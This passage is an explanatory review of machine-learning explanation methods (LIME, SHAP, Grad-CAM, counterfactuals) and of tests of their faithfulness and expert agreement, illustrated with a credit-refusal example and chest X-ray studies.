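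LIME's weak point is how it defines "close". Suppose the lender applied LIME to the credit example, switching factors to the approved applicant's values instead of deleting words. If it weighted all 16 mixtures equally, it would get 2, 2, 3 and 2.5, the same as the Shapley values. If it gave almost all the weight to mixtures that differ from the applicant in one factor, short history and utilisation would rank highest, with 4 each. Lundberg and Lee criticise LIME's weights as rules of thumb and derive the weights that always return Shapley values. The resulting method, KernelSHAP, is a common way to estimate Shapley values.

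LIME can also fail because no weighted sum fits the model, even near the record being explained. Ribeiro and colleagues suggest measuring the fit on the altered copies and reporting it to the user, which a lender could easily do. Nair and colleagues think LIME is unsuitable for explaining credit refusals when the refused and approved records are far apart, because a straight-line approximation around one may be wrong about the other.

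### Heat maps with Grad-CAM

Grad-CAM (Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues, 2016) draws heat maps for convolutional networks, which are widely used on images. Their later layers produce feature maps, coarse grids that each record how strongly a learned pattern appears in each part of the image. To explain the label "pneumonia" on an X-ray, Grad-CAM calculates how much the pneumonia score would change with a small change in each cell of each map. It averages these figures over each map to get that map's weight, adds the weighted maps together, and sets negative results to zero. The user sees the resulting grid stretched over the X-ray as colour.

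The heat map is meant to show which areas contain patterns that raised the score for that label. It omits evidence against the label because the method removes negative values. The map is also coarse, with a grid of 14 by 14 cells in two of the networks that Selvaraju and colleagues used. They concede that such a map can locate a cat without showing why the network called it a tiger cat.

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, objects that knowing which part of an image a network uses does not explain how the network uses it. One of Rudin's illustrations shows two heat maps made from the same photograph of a dog, one for "Siberian husky" and one for "transverse flute", and they look almost identical. Grad-CAM is designed to avoid this by producing a different map for each label, but a doctor who sees the correct lung highlighted in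 red still does not know whether the network responded to the infection or to something else in that area.

Heat maps are more informative when they highlight something that cannot be evidence. Rudin describes a medical network that relied on the word "portable", printed on X-rays to indicate the type of machine. A heat map that was brightest over that word would have revealed this reliance.

### Counterfactual explanations

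A computer can find a counterfactual explanation by searching for an altered record x′. In the method from *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (2017), it looks for the record that makes this sum small:

λ (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

The first term measures how far the model's output for the altered record is from the desired output y′. The second measures how far the altered record is from the real one, x. The program raises λ until the output is close enough to the target. For the distance d, the paper suggests dividing the change in each variable by how much that variable typically varies in the data, then adding up the results. This tends to give answers that change only a few variables, which are easier to understand.

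For the refused applicant, the search has to bring the score down from 9.5 to 6 or less.

| Factor | Shapley value | Score if only this factor matched the approved applicant's | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short history | 2 | 5.5 | Approved |
| High utilisation | 2 | 5.5 | Approved |
| Delinquency | 3 | 6.5 | Refused |
| Inquiries | 2.5 | 7 | Refused |

She can only wait for her history to lengthen, so the useful counterfactual explanation is "with lower utilisation, you would have qualified". The notice that gives two reasons does not include utilisation.

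Both explanations are correct. The Shapley values are shares of the whole gap of 9.5 between her and the approved applicant, and they split the joint effect of 4 so that it is counted only once. The counterfactual explanation compares her with herself after one change, and that change removes the entire joint effect. The effects of the four single changes add up to 13.5, which is more than the gap, so they cannot be shares of it.

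If she follows the notice and clears both the delinquency and the inquiries, her score falls to 4 and she qualifies, but she has fixed two problems when fixing one would have been enough. And as Shanklin and colleagues note, if the lender had the wrong utilisation figure, the notice would give her no reason to check it.

A lender that reports only single changes can miss the reasons for a decision. Shanklin and colleagues also describe a penalty that applies if either of two factors is bad. When both are bad, changing one leaves the penalty in place, so a list of single changes would include neither factor, although Shapley values would assign half the penalty to each. *Axiomatic Foundations of Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) reaches a related, more general result. It divides counterfactual explanations into necessary and sufficient reasons, and finds that necessary reasons are concise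 but do not always exist.

Counterfactual explanations can help to prove discrimination but cannot rule it out. If the smallest change that would reverse a decision includes the applicant's race, the model treated the applicant differently because of race. Race may still have mattered even if that change leaves it out, because other changes could also lead to a different result. *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* gives an example using a small neural network that predicts law students' grades. Some counterfactual explanations for black students changed their race, but those for white students did not.

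Even a change that the applicant can make may be bad advice. *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons* (2019) lists conditions that must hold for such advice to be useful, including that the change affects nothing else important in the applicant's life and that the model stays the same in the meantime. A woman who raises her income by changing jobs may lose the years of service that the model also counts in her favor. The paper applies these assumptions to lists of principal reasons too, since applicants read those as advice.

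### When methods disagree about the same model

In *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022; final version 2024) measured how often explanation methods disagree. They first interviewed 25 data scientists at three US companies in technology and finance. Of these, 22 almost always used several methods on the same prediction, and 21 had often found that the methods disagreed. They compared which factors ranked highest, in what order, and whether each counted for or against the outcome. Almost none compared the numbers themselves, because LIME weights and Shapley values are on different scales. One interviewee had seen bankruptcy count towards a loan refusal in one explanation and against it in another.

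The researchers then ran six attribution methods on models trained on four datasets of tables, text and images. One model was a neural network that predicted the risk category assigned by COMPAS, a commercial tool that US courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. Although this model had only seven inputs, 14 of the 15 pairs of methods ranked them in partly opposite orders for some defendants. The methods disagreed more on text, where most pairs put fewer than a tenth of the top-ranked words in the same position. On images, LIME and KernelSHAP agreed closely when both used the same large regions, with a rank correlation of 0.90, where 1 is perfect agreement. Two methods that scored individual pixels had a correlation of 0.001.

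In a final study, 25 researchers and data scientists, 12 of them from the earlier interviews, compared pairs of explanations selected because they conflicted. When participants saw a conflict, they chose KernelSHAP in 66.7% of the comparisons that included it, and Gradient times Input in 7.0% of those that included it. A third of their reasons concerned the method's theory or how recent it was, 23% were that LIME and SHAP suit tabular data, and 32% were that one explanation fitted their intuition better. Participants who relied on intuition were choosing the more plausible explanation without checking whether it was faithful.

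Fourteen participants had encountered disagreements in their own work. Half of them used personal rules of thumb to settle them, five had no clear way to do so, and only two proposed measuring something such as fidelity to the model. These groups are too small to show how common each approach is across the industry, but the survey does show that experienced users lacked a shared procedure.

Later work has found similar conflicts in credit models. In *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives* (2026), SHAP and LIME shared eight of their ten most important features overall but ranked them differently. LIME's top feature, owning a home, ranked eleventh under SHAP. Counterfactual methods also conflict. *Disagreement amongst counterfactual explanations* (2024) compared about 92,000 explanations and found "alarmingly high disagreement levels", which depended mainly on the dataset and the type of algorithm.

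Even the way a lender prepares its data can change an explanation. *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (2026) tested the effect of replacing exact ages with age bands without changing the classifier. At most 5.8% of predictions changed, but in 45% to 94% of cases, depending on the test, the SHAP values changed substantially while the prediction stayed the same. LIME's values changed less relative to their own noise, partly because they were noisier. Repeated runs of LIME were 2.5 to 4.6 times less consistent than repeated runs of SHAP.

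None of this proves that any particular explanation is false. In *Why do explanations fail?*, Bove, Laugel and colleagues (2024) argue that we should expect LIME and SHAP to differ even when both are faithful, because they start from different assumptions. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) makes the stricter claim that a disagreement is informative only if the methods use the same reference and alter inputs in the same way. When methods conflict, it advises first checking that both explain the same output and group the features in the same way. In the credit example, that check would show that the two methods measure different things, so averaging their results would make no sense.

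### Reading an interpretable model directly

Rudin's answer to these difficulties is to stop using opaque models for high-stakes decisions. An explanation that agrees with the model 90% of the time is wrong 10% of the time, and its reader cannot know which cases those are. Even when the explanation matches the model's output, it may rely on different factors from the model. In Rudin's example, the news organisation ProPublica approximated COMPAS with a simple model that included race and concluded that COMPAS depended on race. COMPAS may instead have relied on age and criminal history, which are correlated with race.

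Rudin also calls it a myth that interpretable models must be less accurate. A program called CORELS used data from Broward County, Florida, to produce a model consisting of three rules. The model predicts an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three prior offences. It predicts no arrest for everyone else. Its error rates were similar to those of COMPAS, which uses more than 130 factors. Rudin calculates that with that many factors to type in, a 1% rate of typing errors would put at least one mistake in more than half of all cases.

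People can also see what a readable model leaves out. COMPAS does not factor in how serious the current offence is, and Rudin suspects that many judges do not know this. If they could read the model, they would know to consider the offence's seriousness separately.

The evidence that interpretable models can match the accuracy of opaque ones is strongest for tables of meaningful facts, such as credit files and criminal records. Rudin accepts that deep learning is much better on images, where "interpretable" is also harder to define. Interpretable models can take more expert time and computing power to build, and a company may earn less from a model that anyone can copy. Rudin therefore proposes that the law forbid opaque models wherever an interpretable one performs equally well, or at least make companies report how accurate an interpretable model would be. The reporting rule seems easier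 to defend, because it would produce the evidence needed to judge the ban.

The main reply is that somebody has to test whether a model is interpretable, as Jacovi and Goldberg argued about attention weights. Ribeiro and colleagues make a similar point about linear models, which they say "may or may not be interpretable". A model with three rules passes such a test easily. For a longer model, a developer could give the intended readers some new cases and see whether they can work out the model's result.

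Even a model that passes does not determine which reasons to give. If a scorecard adds points, each factor's contribution is the difference between the applicant's points and the reference applicant's points for that factor. But Nair and colleagues show that once two factors interact, it is no longer obvious how much each contributed, even if the model has no others. With a model that simple, the lender would still have to decide whether to name the refused applicant's delinquency or her utilisation. If she had the model, though, she could see that choice and make her own calculation.

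### Matching the method to the decision and the reader

These strengths and weaknesses suit the methods to different readers.

| Reader and purpose | Method that fits | What speaks for it | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applicant who wants to qualify next time | Several counterfactual explanations | The lender can confirm each one by running the model again | Whether she can make the change, and whether the model will stay the same |
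| Applicant looking for a mistake in her file | The score with each factor changed alone | It picks out any single entry whose correction would reverse the decision | Penalties that either of two factors can trigger |
| Regulator reviewing many refusals | Baseline Shapley, with one stated rule for choosing the reference | It divides every gap in the same way | Which change would have reversed a given refusal |
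| Developer looking for faults in a text or image model | LIME for text, Grad-CAM for images | Both can expose irrelevant words or areas | How the model used the parts they pick out |
| Judge or caseworker deciding from a few recorded facts | An interpretable model | The reader can see what it omits and take that into account | Which facts to name as the principal reasons |

Doctors who read scans are the hardest group to serve. They have little time, and a heat map is quick to read, but it shows only a location, so it gives them better grounds for rejecting a diagnosis than for accepting one. For decisions about credit, jobs and benefits, where the inputs are mostly facts in a table, an interpretable model is the one to try first.

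A lender that keeps an opaque model can combine methods of explanation in its letters. It could tell the refused applicant that her late payment and recent inquiries contributed most to the gap between her and an applicant it would approve. It could also tell her that lower card balances alone would have been enough for approval.

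## Testing whether the explanation is faithful to the model

The lender can run the model once more with lower card balances to check the statement that lower balances alone would have been enough. Checking that the late payment and the inquiries contributed most is harder, because no single run of a model shows how much a factor contributed. Heat maps and most lists of reasons have the same problem, so researchers have built indirect tests for them.

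It makes sense to start with the general tests that take little work. Randomising the model shows whether the explanation method responds to the model. Planting a known cause in the training data shows whether the method can find that cause. Removing the inputs an explanation cites tests the explanation of one decision by the model in use.

These tests don't rely on people judging whether an explanation looks right. Jacovi and Goldberg rule that out because anyone able to judge would already understand the model and wouldn't need an explanation. They also advise against scoring explanations by comparing them with answers people labelled as correct, since a faithful explanation of a wrong prediction has to include the wrong reasoning.

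### Randomising the model

A neural network stores what it has learned in its weights, so an explanation of the network should change when the weights are replaced with random numbers. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested this on image classifiers in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. They randomised the layers one after another, starting at the output, drew a new heat map at each stage, and measured how closely it resembled the original.

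Grad-CAM passed, and so did the plain gradient, which colours each pixel by how much a small change in it would alter the output. Guided Backpropagation failed because its maps barely changed even when every weight was random. This method is a version of the gradient that discards negative values on the way back through the network. Integrated gradients, which adds up gradients between a blank image and the real one, was harder to judge. The outline of a bird remained visible in its maps after several layers were randomised, but the signs of the pixel values no longer matched the original, which someone looking only at the shapes would have missed.

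In a second version of the test, the researchers trained a network on images with shuffled labels. The network memorised more than 95% of these labels but did no better than chance on new images. If a method produces the same map for this network as for one trained on the correct labels, it cannot explain how the correctly trained network connects images to labels.

The maps from Guided Backpropagation looked much like the output of an edge detector, a simple program that outlines objects without using any model. This helps explain why such maps are plausible, since the parts of an image that a network should use usually have edges. A doctor could easily accept an outline of the lung as evidence that the network had used that part of the image.

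The randomisation test has faults. *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (Binder, Weber and colleagues, 2022) shows that a map of random dots gets an excellent score, because two sets of random dots do not resemble each other. The test can also penalise a good method. Randomising the upper layers leaves the lower ones intact, and if the lower layers don't respond to the lake behind a fish, the upper layers can't use the lake either. A faithful map should therefore leave the lake blank both before and after randomisation, but the test counts this similarity against it. Some networks also have connections that bypass a layer, so much of the output survives when that layer is randomised.

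Binder and colleagues also found that the randomisation test conflicts with other tests. Guided Backpropagation did poorly on it, yet clearly beat the plain gradient when they covered up the areas each map ranked highest. The result also depends on the task. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) used images containing several objects, only one of which determined the label, and both methods passed.

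If a map stays the same after randomisation even though the model's outputs changed, that is a strong warning that the explanation may not be faithful to the model. A map that does change is much weaker evidence that the explanation is faithful. If the method is partly random, as LIME is, the tester should also run it twice on the same model to see how much of the change is noise.

A lender could run the label test by retraining its credit model on shuffled repayment records. If the explanation software still gave each applicant the same reasons as before, those reasons would come from the applicants' files, not from what the model had learned.

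### Planting a known cause

Researchers usually can't tell whether an explanation is right, because they don't know for certain what caused the model's output. They get around this by training a model to rely on something they chose.

In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) pasted a hospital tag onto hand X-rays of children who had not reached puberty, then trained a network to estimate bone age. They did the same with knee X-rays and photographs of dogs, and also tried a striped pattern and a blurred background.

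Planting a cause in the data doesn't guarantee that the network will use it, so the researchers tested whether it did. They took untagged images that the network had put in other categories, added the tag, and measured what share moved to the tagged category. A network counted as relying on the tag if more than 85% moved. It counted as normal if fewer than 10% moved for each of the planted signals.

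They then compared heat maps from four methods using the structural similarity index (SSIM), which measures how alike two images look. They treated 0.2 to 0.4 as weak similarity, 0.5 to 0.7 as moderate and anything above 0.75 as high. These are the results for the tag on hand X-rays.

| Question | Maps compared | Similarity |
|---|---|---|
| Does the method find the tag when the network uses it? | The network's map and an ideal map that marks only the tag | 0.65 to 0.81 |
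| Does it mark the tag when the network ignores it? | A normal network's map and the same ideal map | 0.46 to 0.61 |
| Does anything look wrong on X-rays without the tag? | The tag-reliant network's map and a normal network's map | 0.35 to 0.75 |

The methods found the tag, but they often marked it even when the network didn't use it. So a doctor who sees the tag highlighted can't conclude that the network used it. Guided Backpropagation was the best at finding the tag but also gave the most false alarms. All four methods performed poorly with the blurred background.

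The last row covers the case of an engineer who doesn't know about the tag and has only ordinary X-rays. For three of the four methods, the maps differed from those of a normal network, with a similarity of at most 0.39. But the engineer has no normal network to compare with, and the tag can't appear in a map of an X-ray that doesn't contain it. The researchers also asked 200 people to judge whether models were fit for use. Those who weren't warned about planted signals did not conclusively reject the defective models, whichever type of explanation they saw.

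*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) proposes a measure that works for every type of explanation and argues, more hopefully, that some methods may be able to detect unknown signals.

The planted-cause test is most useful to someone who already suspects a particular cause. Suppose a regulator suspects that a lender's model relies on postcodes. It could plant a postcode effect in a copy of the training data, train a new model on it, and see whether the lender's software reports the effect. If the software misses it, the absence of postcodes from the lender's real letters is little evidence that the lender's model doesn't use them.

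Newer benchmarks try to measure how much each input matters as well as whether the method finds it. *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti, 2026) starts from artificial pictures of birds built from parts such as beaks and wings. A part's true importance is the drop in the model's output when the part is removed. The training images include birds with missing parts, so a wingless bird resembles images the model was trained on. The researchers also turned the birds into silhouettes and then into time series, and added a table with three inputs.

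None of the nine methods tested did well on every type of data. On a similarity scale where 1 is perfect, the best score was 0.38 for silhouettes and 0.52 for time series. On tabular data, the gradient scored 0.98, KernelSHAP 0.60 and LIME 0.56.

The gradient does well in the table because the benchmark defines an input's true importance as the change in output when that input falls by one step out of a hundred, which is almost exactly what the gradient measures. KernelSHAP measures something different, because it compares the input with a reference value of zero. The choice of benchmark could also affect the result in the credit example from the last section. A benchmark that removed one factor at a time would assign utilisation the whole joint effect of 4 and count its Shapley value of 2 as an error.

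*GridVQA-X* (2026) has a related problem. It tests models with questions about scenes in which, provably, only certain objects can affect the correct answer, and it counts any weight an explanation gives to other objects as unfaithful. But a badly trained model might still respond to an irrelevant object, and the test would then penalize a faithful explanation for including that object.

### Removing or keeping the cited inputs

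Tests of a single explanation compare the model's score for the real input, s(x), with its score for an edited one. Higher scores must mean stronger support for the decision, so for a refusal the tester can use the risk score. Two of the most common tests apply to a rationale R, such as the reasons listed in a notice:

comprehensiveness(R) = s(x) − s(x without R)

sufficiency loss(R) = s(x) − s(R alone)

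High comprehensiveness means the score falls a lot when the cited inputs are removed, so the output depended on them. A low sufficiency loss means the cited inputs alone nearly reproduce the score. DeYoung and colleagues introduced both tests for text, where inputs are removed by deleting words.

An attribution φ gives numbers, so a tester can ask whether those numbers predict what the model does. Yeh and colleagues call the average squared error of these predictions infidelity:

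infidelity(φ) = E[ (φ · I − [s(x) − s(x − I)])² ]

Here I is a change to the input, drawn at random from a set that the tester specifies. The term φ · I is the drop in score that the attribution predicts, the term in square brackets is the actual drop, and E is the average over many changes. A lower value indicates a more faithful attribution.

Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, summarises several refinements to the removal tests for text. For example, some average the results over different numbers of removed words, and others alter the model's internal representation of a word instead of deleting it. Sun still regards each test as a diagnostic for one kind of dependence and recommends using it alongside others.

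The main weakness of these tests is that the edited inputs look unlike anything the model saw in training. In *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) trained a network that classified 76.68% of ordinary photographs correctly. Its accuracy fell to 0.5% when they replaced a random 90% of the pixels with an average colour. A new network trained on photographs edited in the same way got 63.53% right, so most of the fall came from the unfamiliar look of the images rather than from lost information.

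Their remedy is called ROAR, for "remove and retrain":

1. Use the explanation method to rank the pixels of every training and test image.
2. Replace the highest-ranked pixels, say the top half, with the average colour.
3. Train new networks from scratch on the edited images and measure their accuracy.
4. Compare the result with the accuracy after replacing random pixels.

If the method ranks pixels well, removing its top-ranked pixels and retraining the model should lower accuracy more than removing random pixels does. Hooker and colleagues first tested this on artificial data with 16 inputs, only four of them informative. They ranked the inputs in the worst possible order, with the informative ones last. Accuracy fell quickly without retraining, which made the ranking look good, but when they retrained the model, accuracy held up until they removed the informative inputs.

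On real photographs, the gradient, integrated gradients and Guided Backpropagation did no better than a random choice of pixels. Two methods that combine the maps from many slightly altered copies of an image did much better.

Retraining also changes what the test measures, because the new networks are not the one that produced the maps. If a lender removes "recent inquiries" and retrains its model, the new model might get the same information from the number of newly opened accounts and remain just as accurate, even though the old model refused the applicant because of her inquiries. ROAR can help a lender choose an explanation method, but it can't confirm the reasons in one person's letter.

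ROAR scores also depend on the shape of the areas a map marks. Song, Cha and Seo (2023), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, removed half of each image from a set of bird photographs without using any model to choose the pixels. Accuracy after retraining was 71% when they removed scattered pixels but only 28% when they removed one solid rectangle. They then blurred ordinary heat maps, which makes the marked areas more solid. Blurring cannot add any information about the network, yet it improved the ROAR score in 76 of 81 comparisons. A random map with equally large patches would be a fairer baseline than scattered pixels.

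In tabular data, "removing" a factor usually means replacing it with a reference value, which can produce the same impossible borrowers as the Shapley calculation. A lender could also follow the bird benchmark by including incomplete records in the training data, but it would have to do this before deploying the model.

### Two notices that the tests rank in opposite orders

In the credit example, delinquency adds 3 to the risk score, inquiries add 2.5, and the joint effect of short history and utilisation adds 4, so the refused applicant's total is 9.5. The lender might send her either of two notices.

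| Notice | Score after replacing the named factors | Comprehensiveness | Score with only the named factors | Sufficiency loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: delinquency and inquiries | 4 | 5.5 | 5.5 | 4 |
| B: utilisation and delinquency | 2.5 | 7 | 3 | 6.5 |

Notice B does better than Notice A on comprehensiveness, because replacing utilisation removes the whole joint effect. It does worse on sufficiency, because utilisation adds nothing without a short history. Comprehensiveness and sufficiency loss both average about 6.1 over all six possible pairs of factors, so a random pair would, on average, beat Notice A on comprehensiveness and Notice B on sufficiency.

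The two tests disagree because the factors interact. Jacovi and Goldberg point out that removal tests assume that the parts of an input contribute independently. If the effects of the four factors added up, a notice with higher comprehensiveness would always have a lower sufficiency loss, and the two tests would agree.

Infidelity can rank the same two attributions differently depending on which changes the tester makes. One attribution gives short history, utilisation, delinquency and inquiries their Shapley values of 2, 2, 3 and 2.5. The second gives them the effects of changing each factor alone, which are 4, 4, 3 and 2.5. If the tester changes one factor at a time, the second attribution predicts every change perfectly and has an infidelity of 0, while the Shapley values have an infidelity of 2. If the tester uses all 16 combinations of factors equally often, the Shapley values still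 have an infidelity of 2, but the second attribution has 4 because it counts the joint effect of short history and utilisation twice.

The tester also has to decide whether to test the notices against the score or the decision. With the cut-off of 6 assumed earlier, the two notices do equally well when tested against the decision. The lender would approve the applicant if the factors in either notice were replaced, so the refusal depended on each set of factors. But the lender would also approve someone who had only the weaknesses in Notice A, or only those in Notice B, so neither set was enough to cause the refusal on its own.

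Shanklin and colleagues prove that any two of the three tests can conflict in this way. They construct a small four-input model and three explanations of the same output, and a different explanation scores best on each test.

### Why the tests disagree

According to Shanklin and colleagues, a faithfulness test combines three choices, and researchers have made them differently:

- **What the explanation claims.** Comprehensiveness suits a claim that the output depended on the listed factors, sufficiency a claim that they were enough.
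- **Which comparisons count.** The tester decides which inputs to change, whether to change them singly or together, and what to replace them with.
- **How to combine the results.** Most tests take an average, but some calculate a correlation between predicted and actual changes.

They rewrite eight published tests in this form and find that each measures a slightly different thing. They argue that researchers do share a concept of faithfulness, in which an explanation is faithful if what it claims about the model is accurate. But someone still has to decide what the explanation claims, based on its form, the rules that govern it and its purpose.

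The sufficiency loss of a refusal notice equals the drop in score from replacing all the factors it leaves out, so the US rule against omitting any principal reason gives some support to sufficiency. But the aim of helping applicants correct their files favours comprehensiveness, or the effect of changing each factor alone. Shanklin and colleagues do not think the law settles how to treat interactions between factors.

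Their analysis also shows that choosing the factors with the largest Shapley values, as Nair and colleagues propose, is equivalent to choosing the notice that scores best on a certain correlation test. A lender that picked its reasons this way would always get the best possible result on that test, so it should check them against a different criterion.

Other researchers are more critical. An earlier study by Miró-Nicolau and two co-authors, which Shanklin and colleagues quote, found that some of these metrics "are not reliable enough to be used in real scenarios". Miró-Nicolau and colleagues cite several more studies that found widely used metrics unstable, and a review that counted over 400 metrics. They blame the lack of a known right answer to check the metrics against, so they favour planted causes.

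Both views have good evidence. Unreliable measurement cannot explain the conflict between the two notices, because the model is known exactly and the calculation contains no noise. But no choice of claim would justify giving a blurred map a better score, or treating a network's confusion over grey images as proof that the missing pixels mattered. Testers can find out which problem they have by fixing all three choices and repeating the test with different random samples. If the result varies, the measurement is unreliable. If the result is stable but another test still disagrees, the two tests are probably checking different claims.

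A low score can also mean that the test is too insensitive to detect anything. To address this, *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026), a study of a language model's internal features, includes pairs of sentences that differ only in the word that carries the sentiment, so the cause of any change is known. It first checks whether the model's output moves in the expected direction, then whether the method picks out the features whose activity changed, and finally whether the attributions match the effect of switching those features off. If the first check fails, a low score on the later checks is not evidence against the explanation.

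### Grading faithfulness by degree

Every explanation simplifies the model, so a researcher who looks hard enough can always find inputs on which the two differ. Jacovi and Goldberg therefore consider it unproductive to keep publishing papers that show another method is "not faithful". They propose asking how faithful a method is for a particular model and task, or for a particular kind of input, and leave the exact measures for others to work out.

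The credit example shows why a grade must be reported with the claim it tests. Replacing the factors in Notice B removes 74% of the applicant's score, but those factors alone reproduce only 32% of it. For Notice A, both figures are 58%. If a lender called Notice B "74% faithful", the figure would be correct, but the applicant could not tell what it was a percentage of.

Grading by type of input is more useful in practice. Suppose a lender tests 10,000 refusals and finds that correcting the stated reasons would have reversed 97% of them, and that most of the exceptions involve people with short credit histories. It could then have a person review the letters to that group. With tabular data, the lender could test every letter, since measuring comprehensiveness and sufficiency for one letter takes only two extra runs of the model. Each applicant could then rely on a result for her own letter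 rather than an average.

### What a test report should state

Shanklin and colleagues recommend publishing the choices behind a test and the reasons for them. The other studies suggest adding the results for a random explanation and a planted cause, because a score means little without something to compare it with. A report for Notice B might contain the following.

| Entry | Example |
|---|---|
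| Claim tested | Replacing utilisation and delinquency lowers the risk score at least as much as replacing any other two factors |
| Model and output | The version in use on the day of the refusal; risk score in log-odds, with a cut-off of 6 |
| How the inputs were changed | Both factors set to the approved applicant's values, with a check that the resulting record could exist |
| How the results were combined | One comparison, so no averaging |
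| Result | Comprehensiveness of 7, against an average of 6.1 for a random pair |
| Results of other tests | Sufficiency loss of 6.5, which is worse than the average for a random pair |
| Planted cause | Whether the software found a postcode effect planted in a copy of the model |
| Known failures | The share of refusals in which the claim is false, and the kinds of applicant affected |
| Reason for choosing this test | The notice should direct applicants to entries whose correction would help most |

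A lender would be most tempted to leave out the entry for other tests. Without it, a reader could easily assume that high utilisation and a late payment were enough for a refusal, but together they bring the score to only 3, half the cut-off.

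## Asking experts whether the explanation is right

A lender can test the reasons in a refusal notice by rerunning its model. Developers of medical AI often ask doctors instead. This measures expert agreement, which is how closely an explanation matches what specialists marked, or how correct they judge it to be. Expert agreement differs from faithfulness, but it can show whether a heat map falls on the part of a lung that a radiologist would examine. Agreement figures depend heavily on how the researchers ran the study.

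### Marking beforehand and rating afterwards

Experts can mark the evidence before they see any explanation. For example, radiologists outline the pneumonia on an X-ray, and researchers compare the outline with the coloured part of the heat map. If the inputs are facts in a table, the experts can rank them. In *Aligning deep learning and interpretable models for blood cell classification* (Cheong, Xu and colleagues, 2026), haematologists ranked the features of each type of blood cell by importance. An underwriter, who approves or rejects loan applications, could similarly rank the facts in a refused applicant's file.

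Alternatively, researchers show experts the finished explanation and ask them to rate it, usually on a scale from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". This is quicker, and it works for written explanations, which nobody can outline in advance. The drawback is that seeing the explanation first influences the expert's judgment. An underwriter who reads "too many recent inquiries" will look for inquiries in the file and find them. If she had read the file first, she might have pointed to the card balances instead.

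Both designs require several choices, starting with the number of experts. If all five members of a panel approve of an explanation, the 95% confidence interval for the share of similar experts who would approve runs from 48% to 100%, even if the panel is a random sample of them. With twelve unanimous experts, the lower limit rises to 74%.

The experts should also be independent of the developers and blinded to which method produced the explanation they are judging. A radiologist who helped design the system may be influenced by knowing which result the team hopes for.

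The choice of cases matters at least as much. Developers who pick the examples tend to pick clear ones, and even a random sample may contain few mistakes. If a model is right 98% of the time, 100 random cases will include about two wrong predictions. The experts will then mostly review explanations of conclusions they already share, and nobody can tell whether they approved of the explanation or only of the diagnosis. Researchers therefore have to add wrong predictions on purpose.

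### Measuring overlap and hits

Researchers usually compare a heat map with an expert's outline by calculating intersection over union (IoU), which is the area the two share divided by the total area they cover. A perfect match scores 1. Suppose the expert's region has 100 pixels, the heat map has 300, and they share 80. Together they cover 100 + 300 − 80 = 320 pixels, so the IoU is 80 / 320 = 0.25. The heat map includes most of the expert's region, but its score is low because it also colours 220 pixels outside that region.

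A heat map has no natural edge, so someone must choose how hot a pixel has to be to count. If the researchers kept only the hottest 100 pixels, and 60 of those lay inside the expert's region, the IoU would rise to 60 / 140, or 0.43, without any change to the map itself.

The same misalignment also lowers IoU more for small areas than for large ones. Suppose two experts outline a square 10 pixels wide, but one places it 3 pixels further to the right. The two squares share 70 of the 130 pixels they cover together, an IoU of 0.54. If the squares were 100 pixels wide, the same shift would give an IoU of 0.94.

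The hit rate is more lenient. It is the share of images in which the hottest point of the map falls inside the expert's region. This suits a doctor who only needs the map to point to the right place. But if a region fills 30% of the image, a point chosen at random would fall inside it 30% of the time, so a good hit rate on large regions may mean little.

IoU also works for rationales. In the credit example, one possible notice named delinquency and inquiries. If an underwriter marked utilisation and delinquency as the main reasons, the two lists would share one factor out of three, giving an IoU of 0.33.

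### Heat maps and radiologists on chest X-rays

None of these scores has an obvious pass mark, because experts don't match each other perfectly either. Researchers at Stanford University dealt with this in 2022 by scoring radiologists the same way they scored heat maps.

The study used 668 chest X-rays from 500 patients. Two radiologists, with 18 and 27 years of experience, outlined each of ten conditions wherever it was present. Their outlines were the ground truth against which everything else was scored. Three other radiologists then outlined the same conditions and marked the single most representative point of each. Their agreement with the ground truth served as a human benchmark, which is a fairer target for a heat map than a perfect score.

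The researchers trained networks with three different designs and tested seven heat map methods, including Grad-CAM and integrated gradients. They scored a map only when the condition was present and the network had detected it, so that missed diagnoses would not lower the map's score. This also made the comparison between the maps and the benchmark radiologists fairer, because the radiologists knew which conditions to look for.

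All seven methods did significantly worse than the human benchmark. Grad-CAM was generally the best, but averaged over the ten conditions, its overlap with the ground truth was 24.0% below the benchmark and its hit rate was 29.4% below. The gaps were largest for lung lesions, at 76.2% for overlap and 65.9% for hit rate.

The results for support devices, such as pacemakers and feeding tubes, are more surprising because they show that a network can detect something very reliably while its heat map points somewhere else. The network's detection score was 0.969, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Yet the hottest point of the map fell on the device in only 35.5% of cases, compared with more than 90% for the radiologists' points. The average IoU was 0.163.

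Grad-CAM's coarse grid is probably part of the reason. On an X-ray about 2,000 pixels wide, each cell is roughly 140 pixels across, which is too large to trace a thin tube. The researchers found that overlap was lower for small, elongated or irregular areas, and higher when the network was more confident. But they could not tell whether the map or the network caused a poor match.

For consolidation, where fluid or other material fills the air spaces of the lung, the heat maps' overlap with the ground truth was 128.1% higher than the radiologists' benchmark. Their overlap was also significantly better for atelectasis, a partial collapse of the lung.

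This doesn't necessarily mean the maps located consolidation better than a radiologist can. The benchmark measures how closely one group of radiologists matches another, and on consolidation the two groups evidently drew quite different outlines. The researchers note that radiologists use discretion when drawing boundaries and that training differs between countries, and the benchmark group had qualified in Vietnam. On hit rate, the heat maps had no significant advantage for any condition, so the groups may have disagreed more about the edges of the consolidation than about its position.

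The radiologists' highest average overlap was only 0.720, for an enlarged heart. If a developer reports an IoU of 0.6 without a human benchmark, readers can't tell whether that is good. The Stanford team published 643 of its expert outlines, on 234 other X-rays, as CheXlocalize so that others can make the comparison.
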